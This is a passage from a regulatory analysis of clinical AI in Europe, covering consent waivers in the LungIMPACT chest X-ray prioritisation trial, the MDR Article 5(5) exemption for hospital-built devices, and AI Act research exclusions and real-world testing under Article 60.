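It can also be unclear whose consent researchers need, because clinicians use the tool but it also affects patients. The Canadian intensive care study asked the tool's users for consent and included patients under a waiver.

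### LungIMPACT: randomising days instead of patients

The LungIMPACT trial in England had all these difficulties. In *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could speed up lung cancer diagnosis by moving suspicious chest X-rays up the reporting queue. Five NHS trusts took part between July 2023 and December 2024. The researchers analysed 93,326 X-rays that GPs or other primary care staff had requested for 86,945 adults.

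The software, a CE-marked product called qXR, analysed every X-ray, and the staff who wrote the reports could always see its markings. The researchers randomised weekdays at each site to prioritisation or no prioritisation. On prioritisation days, the software also sent an alert to the worklist when it suspected an abnormality, so that staff could report that X-ray immediately.

| Median time from X-ray | With prioritisation | Without prioritisation |
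|---|---|---|
| To report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| To CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days |
| To CT scan, scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| To lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| To start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the reduction in reporting time was statistically significant. For the two main outcomes, the ratio between the groups was 0.97 for time to CT (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02) and 0.98 for time to diagnosis (0.83 to 1.16), where 1 means no difference. The diagnosis figure is less precise because only 558 people had lung cancer. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that reports did not arrive early enough to change what happened next, perhaps because hospitals lacked the capacity to report immediately and arrange further tests. They advise against using the prioritisation function in this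 setting.

*Impact of immediate AI enabled patient triage to chest CT* (2023), a study protocol from Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust, argues that individual patient consent was unnecessary because "there is no change to the standard of care". It adds that asking patients would severely disrupt a fast, busy service and probably bias the sample. No patient gave individual consent. Posters and leaflets were to explain the study, and patients had two weeks after the X-ray to opt out by telling the radiographer or contacting the local investigator, which one person did.

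These are the investigators' reasons, and the ethics committee may have had others. The Health Research Authority's official summary, *LungIMPACT*, records that the Cambridge East committee gave a favourable opinion on 21 February 2023 after receiving further information, but it gives no reasons. It also lists a reference number from the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which advises on using confidential patient information without consent. This is puzzling because the protocol treats the project as not needing the group's approval.

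An EU hospital could not safely copy the design. The trial measured the software's accuracy as well as the effect of its alerts, so it looks like a clinical investigation of a CE-marked device. If so, Article 82 requires consent in the form set out in Article 63, and a poster with an opt-out is not enough. The hospital could argue, as the LungIMPACT team did, that it was evaluating a service, but it would be wise to leave the software's accuracy out of the outcomes and ask the device authority first.

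### What consent documents leave out

Individual consent protects patients only if the information they receive is good. For *Informed Consent Disclosures and Minimum Requirements in AI Clinical Trials*, Su, Xiao and colleagues (2026) searched the registry ClinicalTrials.gov in June 2025 and found 114 AI trials with publicly available consent documents. Five researchers extracted the documents' contents and compared them with standards from the World Health Organization and the US National Institutes of Health. They also measured each document's length and reading difficulty.

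| Finding | Documents (of 114) |
|---|---|
| No description of the type or use of AI | 66 (58%) |
| No mention of risks | 21 (18%) |
| Mention of operational or technical risks | 3 (3%) |
| No explanation of what happens to data after withdrawal | 51 (45%) |
| Choice about data after withdrawal | 4 (4%) |
| Both short and readable by the researchers' standard | 16 (14%) |

The researchers counted a document as "short and readable" if it was under 15,000 characters, or about ten minutes' reading, and below a set college-level threshold for difficulty. Documents for riskier trials were no easier to read. Every document included the right to withdraw, but only one had a picture explaining what the AI does.

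The 58% figure needs some care because it combines the type of AI with its use. Most patients lose little by not knowing that a program is a convolutional neural network, but they need to know whether it can influence their diagnosis. The near absence of any mention of technical risks is more worrying, since a wrong output is the most obvious danger of a diagnostic tool.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that patients may have received different final versions or further explanations in person. They did not test what participants understood. The sample includes only trials that had made their documents public, so it may not represent European hospitals. The study does show that a signed form is weak evidence that a patient understood the role of AI. Su and colleagues propose a 15-point checklist that includes the AI's role and autonomy, any departure from standard care, and updates for participants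 if the system changes during the trial.

### The argument for a waiver

The case for replacing individual consent with a notice, as in LungIMPACT, has four premises:

1. The study adds no more than minimal risk.
2. Asking each person is impracticable.
3. The research has enough social value.
4. Patients receive notice and can object.

LungIMPACT's investigators supported the claim of minimal risk by pointing out that qualified staff still reported every X-ray and that only the timing changed. As an additional safeguard for patients in both groups, local specialists reviewed most cases in which the AI and the report disagreed. They recommended action for 4,994 of the 26,505 X-rays they reviewed, including 672 with suspected lung cancer. The paper's abstract gives 6,750 X-rays with actionable findings, but that total appears to include 1,756 that nobody reviewed.

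The objection is that the investigators counted AI support as part of standard care. NICE's *Artificial intelligence AI-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer*, guidance from the body that assesses health technologies in England, calls for more research on how such software affects clinical decisions and the number of people sent for CT scans. If those effects are uncertain, a hospital that installs the software for a study is changing care without yet knowing the risk. The investigators' premise is sound for the timing of reports but weaker for the AI reading itself.

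Impracticability is easier to defend. The team calculated that it needed 265 cancer cases in each group, and only about 0.6% of these X-rays lead to a lung cancer diagnosis, so it needed roughly 100,000 X-rays. An Article 63 interview for each would have been unrealistic. However, a radiographer meets every patient anyway and could ask for consent with a single question. Woznitza and colleagues reply that seeking consent could have led staff to examine the images more closely than usual. This is a stronger argument than the time consent would take, because it suggests that asking would damage the results.

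The trial also has clear social value, because hospitals can now avoid paying for a function that did not help. But a benefit to future patients does not show that today's patients would agree to take part. The waiver also limited the trial. Woznitza and colleagues write that because they did not seek consent, they could compare only prioritisation with no prioritisation, and not AI with no AI.

A trial in Glasgow suggests that this limit can be avoided. Veeva's *Radiograph accelerated detection and identification of cancer in the lung* describes a plan to introduce qXR at different sites in random order and compare costs and outcomes with and without it. According to *Using AI to detect lung cancer from chest x-rays*, the trial includes "unconsented patients" but excludes anyone who has opted out of AI use.

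Notice was the weakest part of LungIMPACT's case. One opt-out among almost 87,000 people could mean that nearly everyone accepted the study, or that few noticed the posters. The protocol also let patients opt out only of the use of their data, not of the AI reading or the prioritisation. More than 80% of respondents in a US survey cited by Su and colleagues wanted to know whenever AI is used in their care, which supports giving notice. A team planning a similar trial could check whether the notice reached patients by asking a sample of them if they knew about the trial.

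On balance, the waiver was justified for a trial that randomised when staff read the X-rays. The same four premises would not justify a waiver for a trial in which AI replaces one of the people reading a scan, because the risk would depend on the AI's accuracy, which the trial is meant to measure.

### The five versions of the ultrasound tool

Version 1 uses stored scans, so a waiver or a national exception for existing data is realistic. The researchers should exclude patients who have objected to research use.

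Consent for Version 2, the hidden live test, depends on whether the device authority considers the test a clinical investigation. If it does, each patient needs the interview and signed form. If not, a notice with an opt-out may be enough where national law and any reviewing committee allow it.

Version 3 needs individual written consent. This is practicable because a clinician spends time with each patient during the scan. The form should state who makes the final diagnosis, that the tool has no CE marking and that it can be wrong. The hospital must also be able to switch the tool off for a patient who refuses.

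In a study of Version 4, the trainees are participants and the researchers should ask for their consent. If the study prolongs the examination or adds images, the researchers also need to ask the patients being scanned for consent.

Version 5 is routine care, so consent to research no longer applies. The consent forms that patients signed covered only the trial, so the hospital cannot treat them as permission to keep using the tool.

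## When a hospital may use a tool it built itself

A hospital that wants to keep using its own software after a trial ends needs either CE marking or the exemption for in-house devices in Article 5(5) of the MDR. Under the exemption, EU law doesn't require a notified body or advance approval, but the hospital must meet every condition in the article and the relevant safety requirements in Annex I of the MDR.

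The exemption is open to health institutions in the EU, meaning organisations whose primary purpose is to care for patients or promote public health. It has no upper risk limit, so software that diagnoses strokes can qualify, but member states may restrict particular types of in-house device. The directive before the MDR did not regulate in-house development, according to *Applying and validating a quality management system for in-house developed medical software*. Article 5(5) therefore gave hospitals new duties as well as an exemption.

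The main guidance is MDCG's *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023), usually cited as MDCG 2023-1.

### The safety requirements that remain

Annex I sets the general safety and performance requirements for all medical devices. Its first chapter requires the hospital to manage risks throughout the device's life, including risks to staff and risks from user error. For a tool that marks scans as normal or abnormal, one such risk is that a tired doctor accepts a wrong "normal" without looking closely at the scan.

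The second chapter covers design and performance. Software must work reliably and repeatably, and its developers must use up-to-date methods for testing and information security. The third chapter covers the information that comes with a device. Much of it is irrelevant to in-house devices, but MDCG still expects operating instructions and a way to identify each version.

A hospital may use a device that does not fully meet an applicable requirement, but it must say so publicly and justify why. MDCG also expects the hospital to keep its proof of compliance up to date, because an inspector will rely on it.

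### The conditions, one by one

The hospital must not transfer the device to another legal entity. A radiology department can let the same hospital's emergency department use its fracture detector, but cannot give it to a private clinic. Staff may use the software remotely. An app that patients use at home does not qualify, even if their doctor at the hospital reads the results.

The hospital must make and use the device under an appropriate quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling the work. The MDR does not define "appropriate". MDCG suggests using the MDR's list for commercial manufacturers as a guide, and the system may cover only the departments involved. If a developer lowers the threshold at which a tool flags a lesion, the records should show who approved the change, how it was tested and when staff began using the new version. Companies often use the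 standard ISO 13485, but it was originally written with physical devices in mind, so a software team will have to adapt it.

The hospital must justify in writing why no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' specific needs well enough. For example, a children's hospital might build a tool for reading bone X-rays because the CE-marked products cover only adults. Equivalence depends on technical, biological and clinical characteristics, including the patients, the users and the critical aspects of performance. MDCG expects the hospital to search the market before it first makes the device, and to carry out regular reviews afterwards. MDCG excludes devices that a hospital makes purely for financial reasons.

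The competent authority can ask for information about the device, including the hospital's reasons for making, modifying and using it. An inspector might ask for the fracture detector's test results and for any complaints from doctors. Some countries also require hospitals to notify the authority without being asked.

The hospital must publish a declaration that names the hospital, identifies the device and confirms that the device meets the requirements of Annex I. MDCG's model form also has columns for the risk class and intended purpose. For example, a patient could find on the hospital's website that it uses its own class IIb program to detect fractures in children.

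The hospital must document how and where it makes the device, how the device works, what it is for and how well it performs. MDCG's examples of what to document include raw materials and control of suppliers. For an AI tool, the closest equivalents are probably the training data and any code or models from outside the hospital. The hospital must also make sure the software it runs matches these documents.

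Once the tool is in use, the hospital must review experience with it and correct any problems. If the fracture detector begins to miss fractures after the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, staff need a way to notice this and switch the detector off. National law determines whether they must also report the incident to an authority.

Finally, the exemption does not cover devices made on an industrial scale. The MDR does not define this term either, but MDCG looks at production volume, the manufacturing process and commercial aspects. Running an in-house test on many samples does not automatically count as industrial scale, and by the same reasoning, neither should using a program to read 50,000 scans a year. The number of copies is a poor measure of scale for software, so an authority would probably give more weight to whether the hospital operates like a supplier.

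### Gathering evidence before routine use

The Article 5(5) exemption covers devices used in ordinary care. A tool that researchers are still testing in a clinical investigation is an investigational device and must follow one of the study routes in the MDR. A hospital therefore cannot start using an untested tool under the exemption and treat the first few hundred patients as its evidence. The hospital needs performance data that support the tool's intended purpose before routine use begins.

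Testing usually starts with stored scans that the developers did not use for training. A silent-mode test can then show whether the software works with live equipment and current patients. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development* (Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues, 2026) recommends both steps, as well as feedback from users on how well the tool fits their work. It also suggests a pilot in which selected clinicians use the tool in a narrow area of practice. A pilot planned to assess safety or performance in patients is a clinical investigation, even if the hospital does not call it one.

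Article 5(5) does not require a clinical investigation for every in-house device. It exempts these devices from everything in the MDR except Annex I, so the article that normally requires companies to run an investigation for class III devices does not apply. In principle, a hospital could introduce a stroke detector with less clinical evidence than a company would need to sell the same program. The hospital would still have to convince an inspector that the detector performs as intended, which is difficult with archive data alone if the benefit depends on how doctors react to the output.

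### Sharing code with a neighbouring hospital

To share a tool, two hospitals must first belong to the same legal entity. MDCG accepts that several hospitals can form one legal entity if they have the same organisational number and quality management system. Two departments in the same building can belong to different entities. The national authority may clarify how its country defines "legal entity".

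If the hospitals are separate entities, sending the working program is a transfer, but sending a written description of how to build it is not, because MDCG does not regard a protocol as a device. The second hospital could follow the description, train its own model and become responsible for the result. Source code is a less clear case. It is text, like the description, but if it comes with the trained model, the second hospital only has to install it, so it is safer to assume that the first hospital has transferred a device.

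The neighbouring hospital could instead send its scans to the first hospital, whose staff would run the tool and return a report. MDCG allows hospitals to share patient specimens and the results from an in-house device, as long as the hospital that made the device produces the results. Scans are not specimens, but the same reasoning applies to them. Giving the neighbouring hospital's doctors their own login would be much harder to defend, because it would make the software available to another legal entity.

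### A university develops and its hospital uses

University hospitals often get their AI from researchers at the affiliated university. If the university and the hospital are separate legal entities, the university cannot use Article 5(5) to make a finished device and give it to the hospital. Most universities would also not count as health institutions, since their primary purpose is teaching and research.

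The hospital can still use the university's work as a component. MDCG allows in-house devices to contain research-use-only products, as long as the finished device meets all the conditions. The hospital would have to set the intended purpose, integrate the model, test it and bring it under its own quality management system. The university's researchers could do some of this work for the hospital under contract.

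This arrangement is credible only if the hospital controls the tool. A hospital will struggle to show that it is the manufacturer if it cannot retrain the model, explain a change or correct a fault without the university. The planned Danish silent trial will send its scans to the Technical University of Denmark for analysis. This is acceptable in a study with the right approvals, but the hospitals would have to reconsider it before using the results in everyday care.

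### A commercial language model with hospital prompts

Suppose a hospital writes prompts that make a commercial language model suggest diagnoses from admission notes. The hospital has given the program a medical purpose, so it acts as the manufacturer. According to MDCG, manufacturing can include making a device from "another type of product", which could include a general language model that the hospital has bought.

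Annex I is harder to meet. It requires repeatable performance, but language models can answer the same question differently on different days. The supplier may also replace the model behind the same interface, and the hospital's test results would then describe software it no longer uses. The hospital needs a fixed version, or at least a contract that gives it notice of each change and time to repeat its tests. Without either, it probably cannot keep its proof of compliance current.

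A hospital may still qualify for the exemption if the model runs on the supplier's servers, because MDCG accepts remote use of software. The supplier must not use the finished tool itself or offer it to other customers.

A hospital has bought a tool rather than made one if the supplier writes the prompts, tests the output and sells the same package elsewhere. Epic built the discharge summary tool that the Groningen hospital uses, so if an authority decided that the tool was a medical device, the hospital could not easily rely on the exemption in Article 5(5).

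### A CE-marked equivalent appears later

A hospital does not immediately lose the exemption when a company launches a similar CE-marked product. MDCG considers the original justification still valid for the start of manufacture, but expects the hospital to review it. If the new product is at least equivalent and meets the patients' needs, the hospital should begin moving to it, though MDCG sets no deadline.

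The comparison covers CE-marked devices that are on the market in the hospital's own country and that it can obtain. A hospital would have a sound reason to keep its in-house tool if a commercial device performed worse on its patients, provided that it had run both on the same cases and recorded the results. This could happen if the company trained its device on images from other scanners. A preference for the in-house tool's interface would be a weak reason unless the interface affects how well the hospital meets patients' needs.

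### In-house tools under the AI Act

AI in a medical device is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act if the AI is the device itself or a safety component of it, and a notified body must assess the device. MDCG's *FAQ on Interplay between MDR/IVDR and the AI Act* (2025), which the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board also endorsed, includes a table that applies these conditions to each class of device. For in-house devices, the table lists "No" both for notified body involvement and for meeting the high-risk conditions.

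The table follows the wording of the act, since Article 5(5) removes the need for a notified body. The result is still odd, because two identical programs can have different legal status if a company sells one and a hospital built the other. The AI Act's main safety duties also don't apply to the hospital's program, even though it gets no independent check.

The table is part of a non-binding document that expressly leaves room for the Commission's own guidance under the AI Act, so a hospital should check how the Commission's classification guidelines treat in-house devices before relying on the table.

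The table also covers only Article 6(1). Emergency triage is on the separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III, so a hospital-built program that ranks patients in an emergency department could be high-risk under that annex. MDCG points out that the act's prohibitions and its transparency rules for certain systems, such as chatbots, do not depend on the device's class.

A tool that fails one of the conditions in Article 5(5) becomes an ordinary medical device. Most diagnostic software would then need assessment by a notified body, and would become a high-risk AI system once the high-risk rules apply to devices in August 2028.

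### How hospitals use the exemption

There is little evidence about how hospitals apply Article 5(5) to AI. The most direct evidence comes from Belgium, where the medicines agency (AFMPS) visited eight randomly chosen hospitals and spoke to the people responsible for their software. It reported the results in *Action thématique logiciels in-house* (2023).

Three of the eight hospitals wrote their own software, mostly for administration, billing, archiving or internal communication. Only one had made something the agency considered a medical device. It was a module in the electronic patient record that combined a patient's data with current vital signs to assign the patient a risk class in intensive care. It is unclear from the report whether the module used AI, but many hospital AI projects are meant to produce the same kind of output.

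The eight hospitals generally knew little or nothing about the conditions in Article 5(5), and had little expertise in judging whether software is a medical device. Several hospitals may therefore be using medical devices without recognising them as such. Eight hospitals are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and practice may have improved since 2023. But Article 5(5) had applied for more than two years by then, and the sample included two university hospitals. Belgian hospitals must also declare in-house manufacture to AFMPS, the Belgian medicines agency. AFMPS found that the hospitals were interested in developing more software, and said it would cover the subject in future inspections.

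Schönfelder and colleagues describe three AI tools from a publicly funded project in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. One drafts discharge letters. The second is a bedside voice assistant that helps patients with medication schedules and language barriers. The third looks for signs that a patient is at risk of a fall, a pressure ulcer or malnutrition, using nursing assessments and a language model that reads progress notes.

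The project's organisers limited it to research and development and excluded clinical testing. The three tools show what hospitals want to build, but not whether a hospital can meet Article 5(5) when using them daily. Their legal status would also differ, because the risk detector predicts harm to individual patients and looks like a medical device, while the voice assistant gives no direct medical advice and may not need the exemption.

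### Local need and the safety objection

The case for the exemption is that companies do not build every tool patients need. Sales of a tool for a rare disease or a small group of children may never cover the cost of certification. Schönfelder and colleagues add that commercial AI often fits badly into hospital routines because its developers designed and tested it away from the ward. A hospital building its own tool can involve its nurses and doctors from the start, use its own data and correct the tool when staff complain. Schönfelder and colleagues based their framework on four workshops and a literature review, and they have not shown that hospitals using it produce safer tools.

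Article 5(5) refers to the needs of the patient group, so a hospital that cites poor workflow fit as a reason to use its own tool has to show that the poor fit affects patients, for instance because staff overlook alerts that appear in a separate program.

The objection is that nobody outside the hospital has to examine the tool before it influences care. The people who judge its safety work for the hospital that paid for it, and often include its developers. The conditions can catch problems later, but only if the hospital knows about the conditions and an authority inspects. The Belgian visits give reason to doubt that hospitals know about them. The objection is stronger for riskier tools, because Article 5(5) sets the same conditions for a class III stroke detector as for a class IIa program.

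Another weakness, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026), is that developers can easily add a feature to software and then claim that no equivalent exists. A trivial difference should not be enough under MDCG's criteria, because they concern patients' needs and critical performance, but no one has to check the hospital's reasoning before it starts using the tool.

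On balance, the exemption is justified where a hospital can identify a patient group that the market does not serve and has staff who can maintain the software for years. It is hard to justify for a high-risk tool in a hospital without such staff. Member states could use their power to restrict certain types of device, or require hospitals to notify the authority before first use. Either measure would cost less than full certification and would at least help the authority decide where to inspect.

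### The proposed changes

The European Commission's proposal COM(2025) 1023 would relax two of the conditions, and a draft report for the European Parliament's health committee would relax two more requirements.

| Subject | Current position | Proposed change | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | No transfer to another legal entity | Transfer to another health institution if public health, patient safety or patient health justifies it, or for a public health emergency | Commission |
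| Equivalent product appears | Hospital should start moving to it, with no fixed deadline | Hospital may make and use its own device for up to 10 more years | Commission |
| Annex I | All relevant requirements apply | Requirements apply proportionately | Committee's draft report |
| Public declaration | Required | Abolished | Committee's draft report |

The committee has since adopted its position on the reform, so hospitals should check which of the draft's changes it kept. None of the changes applies until the reform becomes law.

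The change to transfers would solve the problem of the neighbouring hospital. The wording reproduced by the European nuclear medicine association (EANM, 2026) would require both hospitals to keep the device traceable. The parallel text for laboratory tests also requires the receiving hospital to report incidents to the hospital that made the device, according to LabMed, a British association for laboratory medicine. BioMed Alliance (2026), which represents medical societies, welcomes easier transfers because software from one hospital can help patients in others.

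Freyer and colleagues accept that the changes would make in-house development more worthwhile, but they consider "patient health" a weak limit on transfers, because every medical device is meant to serve patients' health. They also warn that a company's software could reach patients through a hospital's quality management system without being assessed. One of them works for the device manufacturer Philips, which has a commercial interest in the rules for competing tools built by hospitals. But two others, Schönfelder and Stephen Gilbert, helped propose the framework for in-house AI, so the warning does not come only from industry.

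The ten-year period would start when the hospital becomes aware that a marketed device can meet its patients' needs, which gives hospitals a reason not to look for one. Ten years is also very long for AI, since a model from 2027 could still be in use in 2037 or later without a notified body ever having reviewed it. Abolishing the public declaration at the same time would remove the easiest way for patients and researchers to find out that such a tool exists. Allowing more sharing and longer use would give legislators more reason to keep the declaration.

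### The five versions of the ultrasound tool

Versions 1 to 3 are under study, so the hospital does not need the Article 5(5) exemption for them. It can use them to collect the evidence that the exemption will later require. Version 1 can provide the first performance data, Version 2 can reveal problems with live equipment, and Version 3 can show how clinicians respond to the suggested diagnosis.

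Version 4 needs the exemption only if it counts as a device or as an accessory to the scanner. Article 5(5) can cover either, because the exemption extends to accessories.

Version 5 depends on the exemption because it has no CE marking. The hospital should complete the market search, the Annex I documentation and the public declaration before the trial ends, or switch the tool off until they are complete. Equivalent products that appear after in-house use begins are treated more leniently, but the hospital cannot rely on this if its search finds a suitable CE-marked product before then. Its clinicians' familiarity with Version 5 would not justify keeping it.

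## What the AI Act excludes as research and what it regulates as real-world testing

The exemption for in-house devices applies only under the MDR. The AI Act has its own research exclusions, in Article 2(6) and Article 2(8), and its own rules for testing AI outside the laboratory. The exclusions cover most development work, but rarely a trial in which clinicians see the software's output while they treat patients.

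### Two exclusions for research

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exclusion applies to the system for as long as research remains its only purpose. A program that a laboratory uses only to count cells in its experiments could stay outside the act for years, even if staff run it every day.

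Article 2(8) excludes research, testing or development activities that take place before the system goes on the market or into service. The aim can be commercial, so a company training a fracture detector for sale can rely on it while the work stays in the laboratory. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

A hospital can put a system into service without selling it. The definition of "putting into service" reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) includes supplying a system "for own use" for its intended purpose. The research exclusion in Article 2(8) therefore no longer covers a program that a hospital has built and started using in routine care.

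According to Recital 25 of the act, AI systems outside these two exclusions remain subject to it even when someone uses them for research. If a team uses a commercial chatbot to sort articles for a review, for example, the chatbot's provider keeps its ordinary duties.

### A trial whose output affects care

Suppose a hospital has built a program that reads chest X-rays and wants to show the program's findings to doctors in a six-month trial. Research is hardly the program's sole purpose, as Article 2(6) requires, because the doctors use the findings to diagnose patients and the hospital built the program in the hope of using it in ordinary care. The hospital could still argue that the exclusion applies, because the software runs only under the study protocol and staff will switch it off afterwards. Article 2(6) also excludes a system's output, so a generous reading would put even the findings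 that reach patients outside the act.

Article 2(8) does not help either, because the trial tests the program for its intended purpose on real patients.

Losing both exclusions may add few duties for a system that isn't high-risk, because most of the act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. The hospital mainly has to avoid the prohibited practices, follow any transparency rules that apply to the tool, and comply with Article 4 on AI literacy. The July 2026 amendments softened Article 4. Hospitals must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee a particular level.

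### A model that a company later sells

Suppose a university group trains a model on stored scans to learn whether they contain early signs of a disease. The group publishes its results and has no plans for a product, so Article 2(6) excludes the model from the act. Two years later, a company acquires the model and sells it to hospitals. The act applies from the sale onward, and the company is the provider.

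The sale does not make the earlier research unlawful. If the group had planned a product from the start, research would not have been the sole purpose, but Article 2(8) would still have covered the laboratory work. The choice of exclusion therefore matters little until someone uses the model on patients.

A research group's records matter if a company later sells its model, because the provider of a high-risk system must show that its training data meet the quality criteria in Article 10. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), which also covers in-house devices, adds that data practices should be open about why any personal data were originally collected. Without such records, the company could be unable to certify the model. Researchers who think a sale is at all likely should document their data as if the act already applied.

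A model can fall under the act even if it is free. Article 2(12) exempts free and open-source systems unless someone puts them on the market or into service as high-risk systems. A free product can be "on the market" if the supplier offers it as part of a commercial activity. This probably covers a company that gives hospitals a diagnostic program to promote its scanners, but probably not a university that posts a model for other researchers.

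### How a device becomes high-risk, and when

Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that a notified body must assess. This covers software in class IIa, IIb or III but not most class I software.

The device's class under the MDR thus determines its status under the AI Act. As the Medical Device Coordination Group points out, high-risk status never moves a device into a higher MDR class. Any change to the MDR's classes also changes the reach of the AI Act. If the proposed rewording of Rule 11 did move a program down to class I, the program would usually stop being high-risk.

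The July 2026 amendments narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance, automation or quality control no longer counts, unless a failure would endanger someone's health. This change can exempt a program that checks the quality of scans from the high-risk category only if the program is a component of another device. A quality checker that is itself a device and needs assessment by a notified body is high-risk regardless.

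The amendments also postponed the main duties because, according to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

| Date | What applies or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | General start date of the act |
| 2 August 2027 | National test schemes; Commission rules on which provider duties device law already covers |
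| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for Annex III uses, such as emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties for high-risk medical devices |

A triage program that is also a medical device could fall under both of the last two dates. The amended Article 43 requires its provider to follow the MDR's assessment procedure but does not expressly postpone any deadline, so planning for December 2027 is safer.

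Products already in use get a grace period. If a developer lawfully sells or puts into service even one unit of a system before the high-risk duties start to apply to it, later units of the same type are exempt until the design changes significantly. A diagnostic program that reaches the market in early 2028 could qualify. The act as adopted in 2024 also set a compliance deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which could affect public hospitals. The grace period may be short for AI software, because retraining a model could easily change the design significantly.

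### What Article 60 requires

Article 60 allows developers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before sale or routine use. It originally covered only Annex III uses, but the July 2026 amendments extended it to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, which include the MDR.

A company that wants to test a stroke detector without CE marking in a hospital must first write a real-world testing plan that describes the objectives, methods, patients, places, duration and monitoring. It must then submit the plan for approval to the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems under the act. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence.

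The company must also register the test in an EU database. Only the authorities and the Commission can see the entry unless the company agrees to make it public, so a patient would learn more from an ordinary trial registry.

The test may last only as long as necessary, up to six months. The company can extend it by up to six more months if it notifies the authority first and explains why. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company and the hospital must agree in writing who is responsible for what. Participants must give consent under Article 61, and the company must protect those who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

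Finally, people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output effectively. A doctor can ignore a suggested diagnosis but can't undo an operation based on it, so a sensible protocol would require an independent reading of the scan before any irreversible treatment.

During the test, the authority can inspect without warning. The company must report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. It must then reduce the risk at once or suspend the test. The company is also liable for damage under ordinary liability law. Under Article 60(3), these rules do not replace ethics review.

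Article 60 covers testing before software is placed on the market, so it does not apply to a study of software already on the market for the same purpose. A European hospital that repeated the LungIMPACT trial with CE-marked software would be a deployer and would not need a testing plan under the AI Act. Its study might still count as a clinical investigation under the MDR.

### Does an authorised device trial also need an Article 60 plan?

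Article 60 leaves other law on testing these products intact, using the phrase "without prejudice to". Lawyers can read that phrase in more than one way, and which reading is correct matters to anyone running a clinical investigation of AI software.

In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group took roughly the view that following the MDR is enough. Its answer on clinical investigations treats them as real-world testing under the AI Act, but relies on the subparagraph of Article 60(1) that preserves device law. On this reading, a sponsor that follows the MDR would need no second plan. However, the group wrote this when Article 60 covered only Annex III systems, a limit its answer mentions. That limit has since been removed, so the guidance alone can no longer settle the question.

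On one reading, both sets of rules apply, because "without prejudice" often means that another law continues to apply alongside the new one. The act's definition of real-world testing supports this reading. A test does not count as putting a system into service "provided that" the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60 are met. Article 57 concerns supervised test schemes, so a trial outside such a scheme would need to satisfy Article 60. Otherwise, the hospital might be putting a high-risk system into service without meeting the high-risk requirements.

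On one reading, Article 60 is optional for devices. Developers "may" test under it, and recital 26 of the July amendments describes the extension as a way to "allow" more testing and foster innovation. A measure meant to help developers would be unlikely to add an approval to every device trial. A sponsor could then use Article 60 when it wants to check compliance with the AI Act and rely on the MDR alone for an ordinary clinical trial. But device trials already had a lawful route under the MDR, so it is hard to see what the new permission would add.

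Applying both sets of rules would cause practical problems. The Swedish ultrasound trial follows some patients for at least nine months, and many trials recruit for longer than a year. Article 60's twelve-month limit might be workable if it covered only the period when the software is running, not follow-up, but the article does not make that distinction. When participants withdraw, Article 60(5) lets them request the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, whereas the MDR lets researchers keep using data they have already obtained. Sponsors might also have to report the same injury under two laws.

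Patients would also benefit somewhat, because approval of an Article 60 plan would give a public authority a reason to look at how the test works. For a non-invasive device in class IIa or IIb, the device authority may only check that the application is complete.

The case for a compulsory plan is weaker for now because Article 60 already applies, but the Article 6 rules that classify devices as high-risk do not apply to them until August 2028. It is hard to insist on the conditions for testing a high-risk device before the rule that makes it high-risk applies.

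An MDR trial that ends before August 2028 therefore very probably needs no Article 60 plan. After that date, the wording suggests that both sets of rules apply, but the purpose of the 2026 amendment suggests that device trials should be left to the MDR. The sponsor should ask for a written answer on whether both apply when it submits its MDR application. The device authority is by default also the AI Act authority for medical devices, so the sponsor may not need to contact another office.

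### Moving devices to Section B

COM(2025) 1023, the Commission's proposal to reform the MDR, would change the question again by moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The act applies in full alongside the product laws in Section A, but it leaves almost everything to the product law for products in Section B. Devices would keep the high-risk label, but the only operative rules of the act that would apply directly are Article 6(1), the new Article 60a and a group of closing provisions.

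Legislators had already argued about this during the negotiations on the July 2026 amendments. Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines and patient safety, warned in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that committee amendments in the European Parliament would leave devices "high-risk" in name only. MedTech Europe, an industry association, replied in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that safeguards such as human oversight and logging would survive, and that notified bodies specialising in devices would check them as part of the MDR assessment.

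The disagreement is about whether the MDR will contain those safeguards when the AI Act stops providing them. The MDR does not currently contain all of them, and the Medical Device Coordination Group acknowledges that it does not explicitly address risks specific to AI. MedTech Europe's argument works only if legislators add the missing requirements to the MDR in time.

They could follow the approach taken for machinery. The July amendments moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. They also require the Commission to write the equivalent AI requirements into machinery law, effective by 2 August 2028, to avoid a regulatory gap. A similar duty and deadline for devices would address much of Health Action International's concern.

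Under the recital on Section B products, the laws governing those products will in due course incorporate the equivalent of Articles 8 to 15, which concern the system and its design. That range does not include Article 26, which contains the hospital's duties as a deployer. A move to Section B would therefore remove duties from the hospital as well as the manufacturer, unless the revised MDR included something similar to Article 26. The Commission's new power to limit duties that overlap with device law covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so it does not affect Article 26.

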